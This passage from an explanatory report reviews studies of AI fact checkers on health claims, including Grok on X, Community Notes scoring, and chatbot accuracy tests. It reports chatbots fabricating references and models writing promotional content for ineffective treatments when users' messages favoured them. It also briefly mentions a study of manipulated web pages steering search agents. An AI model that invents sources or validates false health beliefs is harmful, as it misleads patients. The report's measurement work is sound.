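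The claims in SciFact and HealthFC are more strictly medical or scientific. According to a comparison by Joseph and colleagues, experts wrote the claims in SciFact, such as "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies". HealthFC took its claims from Medizin Transparent, a health fact-checking website, and one is about whether the herb cat's claw improves the symptoms of joint disease. These claims are clear enough to check, so they are useful for testing whether software can read evidence, but they are a poor guide to how it would handle the pineapple juice post.

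### How to grade the evidence

Once a panel knows what a claim means, it must decide how far to trust the studies. Many guideline panels use GRADE, a system that Gordon Guyatt and colleagues described in the *BMJ* in 2008. It rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments, start at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies were badly run, contradict each other, are too small to give a precise answer, or involved different people or outcomes from those in the claim. It also lowers the rating if researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational studies, for instance when the effect is very large.

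High certainty can justify a verdict of "false" as well as "true". For example, a panel can be highly certain that a treatment doesn't work. When certainty is very low, neither verdict is justified. A checker that answers "false" whenever it finds no good study wrongly treats a lack of evidence as evidence against the claim.

Panels also can't demand a trial for every claim. In FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), the psychiatry professor David Mandell explains that a new trial of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine would be unethical if it compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children, because it would mean withholding a vaccine known to protect children from some of them. Researchers therefore compare the records of vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

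The quality of such studies varies a lot. A 2014 study compared the rise in autism cases with the rise in the amount of aluminium in recommended vaccines. Mandell calls this kind of comparison, based on broad trends without individual records, the weakest form of epidemiological evidence. Many things rose over the same years, and such a study can't show whether the children who received more aluminium were the ones who developed autism. A Danish study published in July 2025 tested this directly with individual records for more than 1.2 million children and found no association.

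### When an official body changes its position

A verdict also needs a date, because evidence and official advice change. PUBHEALTH draws on articles published between 1995 and May 2020, so its Covid-19 labels predate most research on the disease. An auditor who used them today could penalise a checker for verdicts based on later studies. Auditors can prevent this by recording the date of each verdict and of the latest evidence the panel considered.

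Official bodies can also contradict one another, or themselves. In the 2024 version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote that researchers had found no links between any vaccine ingredients and autism. On 19 November 2025, the agency rewrote the page to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept "Vaccines do not cause autism" as a heading, with an asterisk. During his confirmation process, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had agreed with Senator Bill Cassidy not to remove government vaccine guidance, according to Axios (2025).

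The CDC's new page cites real reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to decide whether the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough is linked to autism. The CDC also acknowledges that reviews found high-strength evidence of no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, though it stresses that this evidence is observational. FactCheck.org reports that scientists have studied most of the infant vaccines for a link to autism in some way, but not always one at a time.

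However, these gaps are not evidence that vaccines cause autism. Scientists can't prove that a link is impossible. They can only keep looking for one in well-designed studies. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and said they show no link. The CDC page cites the 2014 trend study and picks out two results from the Danish study's supplementary material. The Danish study's secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons, so some would look significant by chance.

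Other official sources still disagreed with the new page. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reports that other pages on the CDC's website, and pages on the Food and Drug Administration's, still said that studies show no link between vaccines and autism. In a December letter, the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID, 2025) urged the CDC to restore the scientific consensus. The CDC changed the page again in July 2026 but still called the claim not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*). In August, Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026) reported that Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

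If an auditor had treated the CDC as the final authority, the right verdict would have changed overnight without any new study to justify it. An auditor does better to ask what evidence prompted a change, who prepared it, and whether other expert bodies accept it. FactCheck.org cites press reports that the agency's career staff were not involved in the November revision. The auditor should also separate claims about vaccines from claims about what the CDC has said, as in these illustrative verdicts.

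| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The MMR vaccine causes autism" | False | Reviews found high-strength evidence of no association |
| "Vaccines cause autism" | False | Many large studies have looked for a link and found none |
| "Scientists have tested every infant vaccine separately for a link to autism" | False | They have studied some vaccines only in combination with others |
| "The CDC says vaccines do not cause autism" | True on 18 November 2025, mixed on 20 November | The agency kept the sentence as a heading but rejected it in the text |

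Official medical bodies sometimes disagree for good reason. Two of them may read the same trials and recommend different ages for starting cancer screening, because they weigh early detection against unnecessary treatment differently. In such cases the auditor should mark the claim as contested, and accept either recommendation if the checker states whose it is and mentions the other.

### A procedure for building the reference standard

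No study has tested a complete procedure for public medical claims. The procedure below combines the pharmacists' method with remedies for the problems that Joseph and colleagues found.

1. **Collect and interpret the claims.** The auditor samples claims that people have actually put to checkers and keeps the surrounding post. For each claim, the auditor writes down the population, treatment, comparison, outcome and time frame. If a claim has several plausible readings, the panel judges each one.
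2. **Gather the evidence.** A trained searcher looks for systematic reviews, trials, observational studies and drug safety reports, and records the date of the search. Every panel member receives the same full documents and may add to them.
3. **Choose a panel.** At least three clinicians judge each claim, including someone who specialises in the condition. None should work for the company that runs the checker.
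4. **Rate independently.** The clinicians work alone, without seeing the checker's verdict. They record the certainty of the evidence, the verdict and the severity of a possible error as separate answers. The verdicts are true, false, mixed and cannot be verified. Anyone who chooses "cannot be verified" states whether the claim is too vague, nobody has studied it, or the studies conflict.
5. **Adjudicate.** Where verdicts differ, the clinicians read each other's reasons and may change their minds. If they still disagree, another specialist decides whether one side has made a mistake, such as misreading a trial. If neither has, the auditor marks the claim as contested and does not force a majority verdict.
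6. **Publish the disagreement.** The auditor releases each claim, its interpretation, the evidence, the first ratings, the final verdict and any dissent. Kappa should appear beside the plain percentage of agreement.

If each judgement took 20 minutes, three clinicians would need 200 hours in total to rate 200 claims, before any adjudication. An auditor with less money could have one clinician rate the claims that a prescribing guide settles and have all three rate the rest, plus a few of the easy claims as a check.

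The labels also determine how to score the checker. On claims with an agreed verdict of true or false, the auditor can measure the rates of missed falsehoods and false alarms, and later correct them for any mistakes in the reference standard. On claims that nobody can verify, the checker should get credit only for saying so, and a confident "true" or "false" should count as a separate type of error. On contested claims, the auditor can check whether the justification mentions that experts disagree. The auditor should report these groups separately so that a perfect score on statements about drugs doesn't obscure poor performance on vague Reddit posts.

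## How accurate are the fact checkers built into social media?

X is the easiest platform for studying automated fact checkers in use. Grok's exchanges with users are public, and X releases its Community Notes, their ratings and the code that scores the notes, so researchers can examine thousands of real verdicts without the company's help. They still need a way to tell which verdicts are right, and so far have relied on professional fact-checkers, a second language model, or the votes of Community Notes raters.

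### Grok against professional fact-checkers

The largest study is *@Grok Is This True?* (2025) by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who have revised it several times. It covers more than 1.5 million requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X, down from 1,671,841 in an earlier version. In that version, 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots were for fact-checking, mostly about politics, economics and current events.

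The researchers tested the bots' accuracy by comparing them with human fact-checkers. In the latest version, according to Wack and Warren, three hired professionals rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. The results changed noticeably as the sample grew.

| | Earlier version (100 posts) | September 2026 version (188 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
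| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

Grok did significantly worse than the fact-checkers on the first sample, but on the new, larger sample the gap could be due to chance. More than half of the narrowing came from the fact-checkers agreeing with each other less often.

Grok's 57.9% is its rate of agreement with a fact-checker, which can differ from its accuracy because fact-checkers also make mistakes. Suppose that each fact-checker independently picks the right label with probability *q*, and splits any mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)²/2, which equals 59.3% when *q* is about 75%. Even a checker that was always right would therefore agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time, and Grok's 57.9% would correspond to an accuracy of about 73%. On the earlier figures, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 79% for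 a fact-checker and 65% for Grok.

These are illustrations, not estimates, because real mistakes aren't independent, and a confusing post tends to confuse everyone. But they show that an auditor can't interpret a checker's agreement with experts without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. This is a serious problem in medicine, where clinicians often disagree about vague claims.

The two bots also disagreed. In the earlier version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so at least one bot gave an outright wrong verdict on half that share or more, a minimum of 6.8% of these posts. An auditor can calculate this minimum without consulting experts, but it misses every error the bots share.

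Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with Community Notes. The bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had called misleading, according to Glauser (2026) in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* Some of these verdicts would be missed falsehoods, but a post can be misleading without being false. Wack and Warren used Claude to classify 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true. Of these notes, 37.4% did not dispute the post's central claim but, for instance, objected to its framing or added missing context. Another 57.3% called the central claim false, so either the note or Grok was wrong, but Wack and Warren did not determine which.

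### Why the bot did worse than the model behind the API

Programmers can also send questions to Grok through an API, which bypasses X's public threads. Rand reported that, on the earlier sample of 100 posts, Grok-4 agreed with fact-checkers 64% of the time through the API, compared with 55% for the bot on X. The API version agreed with the fact-checkers as often as they agreed with each other.

The difference could have several causes. The bot may have been running an older model for part of the period, and it has its own instructions and reads the surrounding thread. It also had to answer when the user asked. A researcher who asks the API the same question months later may give the model access to evidence that didn't exist at the time, including a published fact check of the claim. Full Fact saw this happen when it asked chatbots about some AI-generated images of Earth before and after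 publishing an article about them. On the second attempt, Grok used the article and correctly said that the images weren't real.

An API test is quick and cheap, so auditors will be tempted to rely on it. If the nine-point gap is typical, those who do would overestimate how well the public bot performs. To test what readers see, an auditor has to collect the bot's public replies or put claims to it on X soon after the claims begin to circulate.

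AI fact checkers are probably least reliable on breaking news. Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins who studies misinformation, told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with often-repeated myths but that its limits are glaring when events are unfolding. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes one such case. Medical claims vary in the same way. Human fact-checkers have had years to check the claim that vitamin C cures flu, but if a rumour about a drug recall started this morning, a bot has no published check to find.

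### Who reads the answer, and who believes it

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied how people use Grok but did not assess its accuracy. They took a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025, the first months after Grok was added to X. A language model sorted the exchanges by purpose and topic, classifying 17.8% as requests to verify something and another 36.6% as general requests for information.

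Most of Grok's replies reached few people. X displayed the median reply 44 times, and it received no likes, replies or reposts. About 77% of users in the sample asked Grok something only once. Grok mostly answered people who were already in a thread, where casual readers are unlikely to look.

A small audience limits how far a mistake can spread, but the mistake can still harm the person who asked, who may be about to take the supplement in question. An auditor who counted impressions would miss that risk. Most of Grok's answers don't name a source, so readers have little opportunity to check them.

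There is good evidence that readers believe these bots. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact checks shifted people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks had in other studies. Rand says beliefs shifted towards whatever the fact check concluded. If that also holds for wrong verdicts, the benefit of a persuasive checker depends on its accuracy.

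When participants were told which model had written the fact check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Use of the bots also differed by party, with Republicans more likely to ask Grok and Democrats more likely to ask Perplexity. A health verdict could therefore persuade some readers and not others for reasons unrelated to the evidence. An audit that measures changes in belief should report them separately for each political group.

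### Doubted posts are often true

Wack and Warren wanted to know how many of the posts that people question are true. They sampled a random 10% of the replies that tagged Grok and included one of four phrases, such as "is this true". After removing deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 29,294 questioned posts. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true".

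That percentage describes Grok's verdicts, and some of them will be wrong. To check them, Wack and Warren used a Perplexity model with web search to judge 600 of the queries. Where that model reached a clear verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than the 52.6% agreement between the two bots, partly because they leave out mixed and unresolved verdicts. They could also overstate Grok's accuracy, because both models may make the same mistakes.

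The overall share of true posts hardly depends on which model is right. Counting every query separately, Wack and Warren found that 46.9% of Grok's verdicts were "true". If Perplexity were always right when the two disagreed, 84.2% of those verdicts would stay "true" and 20.2% of the "false" verdicts would become "true". The corrected share would be 0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202, or 50.2%. Nearly one verdict in five would change, but the share would rise by only about three points because the errors mostly cancel out. A checker can therefore produce a believable mix of verdicts while getting many individual claims wrong.

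Some of Grok's mixed verdicts may also be false alarms. Perplexity reached a clear verdict on 167 of the claims that Grok called mixed, and judged the central claim accurate in 100 of them. Grok may have been right to add a caveat, but some readers who doubted a true post probably still doubted it after reading Grok's verdict.

Wack and Warren looked at about 118,000 claims checked by human fact-checkers at 39 professional organisations and found that only 8% of the verdicts were "true". The organisations mostly choose false claims to check. An auditor who took test claims from their archives would therefore have too few true ones to measure well how often an automated checker calls a true claim false.

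Community Notes can't help either, because X never displays a note that confirms a post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts. Raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but X displayed none of them. Wack and Warren traced this to a setting in the scoring code that limits the two rules for displaying notes to those that call a post misleading. The three rules for rejecting notes apply to both kinds.

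X paused scoring of confirming notes in March 2022, after raters often said the post didn't need a note. It has since resumed scoring them and says it plans to let them qualify for display.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the scoring code treats as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple majority doesn't decide whether the note appears. The code fits a model that predicts each rating from four parts:

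predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The model estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without data on raters' politics, but the viewpoint it estimates corresponds closely to left and right. If right-leaning raters like a note and left-leaning raters dislike it, the model attributes the pattern to the last term and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises if both groups like the note, because slant can't explain their approval. X displays the note if the score passes a cut-off.

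The model also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, which stops a few early votes from putting a note on display. The pull is equally strong for every note, so it has less effect on notes with more ratings. In a simplified version, a note with *n* ratings that average *d* above expectation receives a score of *nd* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* is the strength of the pull. Suppose, with invented values, that *d* is 0.5, *k* is 10 and the cut-off is 0.40. A note with 51 ratings then scores 0.42 and appears, while an equally well-liked note with 22 ratings scores 0.34 and does not.

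Those two figures are the median numbers of ratings for human and AI notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker. Earlier notes are visible for longer and collect more ratings. During the study, X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while human volunteers could write a note whenever they noticed a problem. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note.

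### AI notes against human notes

Li and Bakker's AI note writer ran from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, a Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for another 6.9% because there was too little evidence.

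X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI writer's late start could explain the difference, so Li and Bakker compared the notes in two other ways.

The first analysis covered 108,169 individual ratings and allowed for differences between raters and between notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

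The second comparison recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. This removed the AI notes' disadvantage in exposure but left only 13,721 ratings. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. A slightly higher share of AI notes passed the cut-off for display, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Li and Bakker could not tell which note a rater had read first, so someone who learned the facts from an early human note may have judged the later AI note differently. The study also covers only one AI writer. SpaceXAI's Community Writer, a different system, could be better or worse.

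### Whether a helpful note is an accurate one

Raters preferred the AI notes to human notes on the same posts, but did not find them more accurate. Among ratings that were at least partly critical, raters chose the tag "incorrect" to explain their rating 24.0% of the time for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%).

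These tags are also only opinions. A rater can quickly see whether a note cites a source and uses neutral language, but checking whether a trial supports the claim takes much longer. Li and Bakker found that AI notes cited websites with better reputations for accuracy. Citing a reputable website helps, but the writer may still have misread the page or applied it to the wrong patients.

The scoring method creates a further problem for medical claims because it relies on agreement between people who usually disagree about politics. This helps when a false claim appeals to one side, but many medical misconceptions have nothing to do with politics. For example, if raters on the left and right both believe that cranberry juice cures urinary infections, their approval raises the helpfulness score of a note that wrongly says so, and X displays the note.

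Conversely, an accurate note may never appear. Suppose a note correctly says that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, but right-leaning raters reject it. The model attributes the split to slant, which can keep the note from being shown. Both examples are hypothetical, but they follow from how the scoring works. A high score is good evidence that people with different politics find a note acceptable, but much weaker evidence that its medical claims are correct.

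A mistaken note can also do damage before raters finish scoring it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that wrongly disputed when a protest video was filmed. A screenshot of it spread before raters had finished, and led to accusations that the broadcaster MSNBC had manipulated viewers. An auditor who looked only at displayed notes would miss a case like this.

Notes are not a fully independent test of Grok either, so when the two agree, both may be wrong in the same way. Li and Bakker's writer used Grok for its research, and the Community Writer uses Grok models to draft its notes. Even among the human notes that Li and Bakker studied, 2.6% linked to Grok's account on X.

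### Whether reply bots discourage human volunteers

If people can get an answer from Grok in a minute, they may stop writing and requesting Community Notes. Indicator reports on a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project Community Notes activity without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, note requests, notes and ratings were all significantly below this projection.

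Renault and colleagues also found that new notes fell sharply after the launch, but they said their data could not show that Grok caused the fall. The same caution applies to Zhou and Hou's result. Three months is a short time from which to project a trend, and any other change on X that spring could have contributed.

Bobek and colleagues looked at individual posts and found no significant link between how often people had asked Grok about a post and whether it received a note request or a displayed note, after allowing for the post's popularity. This doesn't contradict the overall decline, because volunteers may have lost interest in the whole programme without deciding post by post whether Grok had already dealt with the problem.

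Losing volunteers would matter because notes and bot replies reach different people. A displayed note appears under the post for everyone, but most people who see the post never see Grok's reply. However, notes are much slower and rarer. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok answered in a median of 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed note.

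AI writers can replace some of the missing notes but not the raters, whose judgement is the main check on AI-written notes. The AI writers' share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. If Grok has reduced the number of ratings, as Zhou and Hou suggest, fewer people are checking a growing volume of AI-written notes.

### What the studies found about health

These studies contain very little about health, and the table gives their main findings.

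| Study | Health material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wack and Warren | 723 questioned posts | Grok called 49.6% true, among those it judged true or false; 21.7% had a note and 4.7% had a displayed note |
| Bobek and colleagues | 8.7% of exchanges, or about 14,700 | 5.9% of the health posts that people asked about received a note |
| *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* | AI and human notes on health posts | Raters preferred the AI notes, and by more than on most other topics |

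None of these results is an accuracy rate. Wack and Warren's 49.6% comes from Grok's own ratings of the posts. Bobek and colleagues counted notes without checking whether they were right. Their percentage also isn't comparable with Wack and Warren's, because it covers every kind of request to Grok. Li and Bakker call their comparison of topics exploratory. They suggest that AI does well on health because authoritative sources are plentiful. That is plausible, but their raters were ordinary users, not clinicians.

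It is unclear how many health claims people put to Grok. Wack and Warren sorted posts by keywords such as "vaccine", "cancer" and "doctor". A post that said only "Vitamin C cures flu" or "Sodium bromide is a safe substitute for table salt" would match none of their health terms and would be counted among the 12,106 posts they labelled "other or unclear". But a post about a drug arrest could count as health because it contains the word "drug". Bobek and colleagues had a language model read each exchange, which should work better, but their two human annotators agreed only moderately on topics (a kappa of 0.558).

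Renault and colleagues did compare Grok with human experts, but those experts were fact-checkers, and 188 posts are too few to estimate accuracy well on a single topic. If 8.7% of them were about health, as in Bobek and colleagues' sample, there would be only about 16. If Grok was right on 12 of those, its true accuracy on health could still be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A sample of 16 posts would also provide almost no information about rare but severe errors.

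Wack and Warren's data would be a practical place to start. They published identifiers for the posts they studied, so an auditor could retrieve the health posts that are still online, along with Grok's answers. Clinicians could begin with the 34 or so health posts that had a displayed note. Notes appeared on 8.4% of the health posts that Grok judged false and 3.3% of those it judged true, so the clinicians would probably find cases where Grok and the note disagreed. At 20 minutes per claim, each clinician would need about 11 hours to review all 34 posts, or 241 hours for the full set of 723. The smaller review could find specific medical errors by Grok or the notes, but only the larger one could begin to show how often Grok is wrong about health.

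## How reliable are chatbots and search summaries for checking health claims?

People who check a health claim with AI usually ask a chatbot or read the summary above a page of search results. Outside tests disagree widely about how reliable these are. Of two studies published within about two months of each other in 2026, one found that half of the chatbots' health answers were problematic, and the other found that four chatbots answered 86% to 98% of vaccine questions correctly. The studies tested chatbots of different ages, but they also used different questions, raters and definitions of "wrong".

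### Half wrong, or nine-tenths right

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published the more alarming result in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they put 50 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok in February 2025. There were ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all areas where misinformation is common. The researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice. In one, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), they asked how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes that the benefits exist.

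CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that two experts in each field rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. They also looked for false balance, where an answer treats scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition.

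The chatbots' references were worse than their answers. The median completeness score for references was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, partly because they cited sources that don't exist. Readers who followed the references to check an answer would often have found no source.

The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality, though Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict. BMJ Group reports 29 such answers out of 50, but the z-score of 2.07 reported by HealthDay corresponds to about 15. The 29 probably includes all of Grok's problematic answers, not just the highly problematic ones.

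Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) found more encouraging results in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*. In March 2026 they gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish from a public vaccine information website. Gemini 3 answered 88 correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 87, Copilot 83 and ChatGPT-5.3 77. All four chose the wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine. ChatGPT and Copilot, which ran on versions of the same model, also both wrongly answered a question about whether mRNA from Covid-19 vaccines has long-term effects.

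These scores may be too high, because the quiz is online and may have been in the models' training data. Some answers marked wrong may also have been correct, because the questions date from May 2025 and Poland revises its vaccination schedule every year. Siebielec and Raciborski suspect that the chatbots mixed up old and new rules, but a chatbot that correctly gave the 2026 rules could also have been marked wrong.

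### How the question is put

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, but an open question may call for a list, and any item on it can be wrong. In the February 2025 test, open prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

This explains only part of the gap between the two studies. If half of Tiller's prompts were closed, then about 60% of the closed answers were free of problems, which is still well below 86%. Siebielec and Raciborski also asked two neutral open questions about vaccination, and their reviewers found the answers accurate but vague. A question's slant may therefore matter as well as its format.

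In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of slant in a user's messages. They wrote two versions of a five-message script about a cancer treatment, which differed only in a few words, such as "effective" and "ineffective". Between March and September 2025, they ran both versions on 14 models for 15 standard and 15 alternative treatments. When the user's view contradicted the evidence, 14.4% of conversations were unsafe, compared with 5.1% when it agreed. For alternative treatments, the rate was 15.4% when the user promoted the treatment and 1.6% when the user doubted it.

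For fact checking, the details are less worrying than these percentages. The last message in each script asked the model to write promotional content, and in 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure, the failure was writing this content. A user's false belief made models much more willing to write an advertisement for a useless therapy, but lowered their score for accuracy about the evidence only from 2.80 to 2.68 out of 3.

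The exact rates are also uncertain because another language model, GPT-5-mini, did the scoring. In a pilot of 88 conversations, its overall classification matched the human one 72.7% of the time. The comparison between the two wordings is more reliable than either rate, provided the scorer made similar mistakes on both.

Kouzy and colleagues also found that 14.7% of conversations were unsafe when they sent the five messages in separate chats, compared with 5.2% in one continuous chat. Someone checking a claim may well ask a single question and leave, so the separate chats are closer to that kind of use.

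### What newer models get wrong

The companies have since replaced the models that Tiller's team tested. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) records that GPT-5.3 Instant was ChatGPT's default model in April 2026 and that OpenAI released the GPT-5.5 family on 23 April. OpenAI also introduced Health in ChatGPT, a mode with extra medical training, and made it widely available in the United States from 23 July. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta announced an AI update in April 2026 with a major focus on health and said over 1,000 physicians had helped prepare its training data.

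In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three more recent models, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, the same 150 questions about asthma, pneumonia and other respiratory problems through the companies' own websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). A panel set the acceptable answers in advance, and two respiratory physicians rated the replies without knowing which model had produced them.

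| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Answers with a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies where the advice was not urgent enough | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent when asked again about ten days later | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

These results are much better than those from February 2025, but the questions weren't designed to mislead. Most were also about what a patient should do, which is a different task from judging whether a claim is true. A third described emergencies, probably a far larger share than in real users' questions, so the overall percentages don't estimate how often these chatbots fail in ordinary use.

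In a smaller test of models from the same generation, the error rate depended heavily on what counted as an error. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports the test, which covered 44 answers about a wrist injury. Four of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 11 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, as did four of Copilot's, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such mistakes. None of the 44 answers was potentially harmful, so Gemini's error rate falls from 36% to zero if only potentially harmful answers count.

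Studies differ in how they score a chatbot's advice to "consult your doctor". *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which tests whether manipulated web pages can lead AI systems to endorse false claims, counts an answer that recommends a treatment as an endorsement even if it includes this advice. Other researchers count the advice as a safeguard.

Later studies also found fabricated references and potentially harmful content, two weaknesses from the February 2025 test. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* reports that all five chatbots it covers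 produced potentially harmful content in answers about vegetarian and vegan diets.

### Google's summaries on pregnancy and baby care

Google's AI Overviews reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, tested them with questions about pregnancy and baby care. They took 10.4 million Bing searches, selected those with words such as "baby" or "pregnant", and removed searches about animals, celebrities and other irrelevant subjects. They sampled 1,037 of the remaining clearly worded questions across six types, such as "when", "how to" and yes/no questions. They then wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 157 yes/no questions, asking for example whether juice is safe or unsafe for infants, which brought the total to 1,508. They used software to enter the questions into Google on 8 and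 9 April 2025 without logging in.

An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions. On 322 of the results pages, Google also showed a featured snippet, a passage taken from a website. Three coders compared the two answers and found 32.3% of the pairs inconsistent.

That is not an error rate, because the coders did not check either answer against medical evidence. Only 1.8% of the pairs, or about six, contradicted each other outright. One was about feta cheese, which can carry listeria, an infection that can cause miscarriage. Another 18.7% gave numbers that didn't match, and 11.8% differed in some other way, such as the conditions they attached to the advice. As with Grok and Perplexity on X, an outright contradiction shows only that at least one answer was wrong, and here it may have been the snippet. Outright contradictions were more common among yes/no questions, at 11.1%, but that figure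 comes from only a few pairs.

Hu and colleagues found that only about 11% of AI Overviews advised consulting a health professional, although they acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need that advice. Among the most frequently cited websites, low-credibility ones such as shops and social media made up 17% of the AI Overviews' sources, compared with 35% of the ordinary search results.

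The researchers found no significant relationship between the slant of a question and the slant of the AI Overview, which suggests that search summaries may be less sensitive to leading questions than chatbots are. This doesn't contradict Kouzy and colleagues, who measured safety and included requests for advertising.

The researchers also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had hidden from users but left in the code of results pages. Some of these contained anti-vaccination material, and only 31% were consistent with the snippet, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Google was therefore filtering out some poor summaries, and it has since withdrawn others on health. An auditor who collected the code without checking which summaries were visible would have scored answers that users never saw.

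### Before and after a human check

A chatbot with web search may give the right verdict only because a human fact-checker has already published it. Full Fact has tested for this effect since February 2026. Its reporters write a neutral question about a claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their fact check, and again afterwards.

Full Fact reported 39 major errors in the first five months but doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate. After publication, every model that had wrongly accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window corrected its answer. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected other mistakes, citing Full Fact's articles. But Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to call genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then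 said he was not the mayor.

Almost none of the listed errors concern health. Most involve fake or mislabelled images, which are harder to check than a sentence about a drug. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how often chatbots get medical claims wrong, but better evidence that their accuracy can depend on fact checks by people. Researchers could measure how much it does by asking chatbots about new medical claims before and after the first human check appears.

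Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it, when published fact checks were available. OpenAI also objected that the API doesn't reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience.

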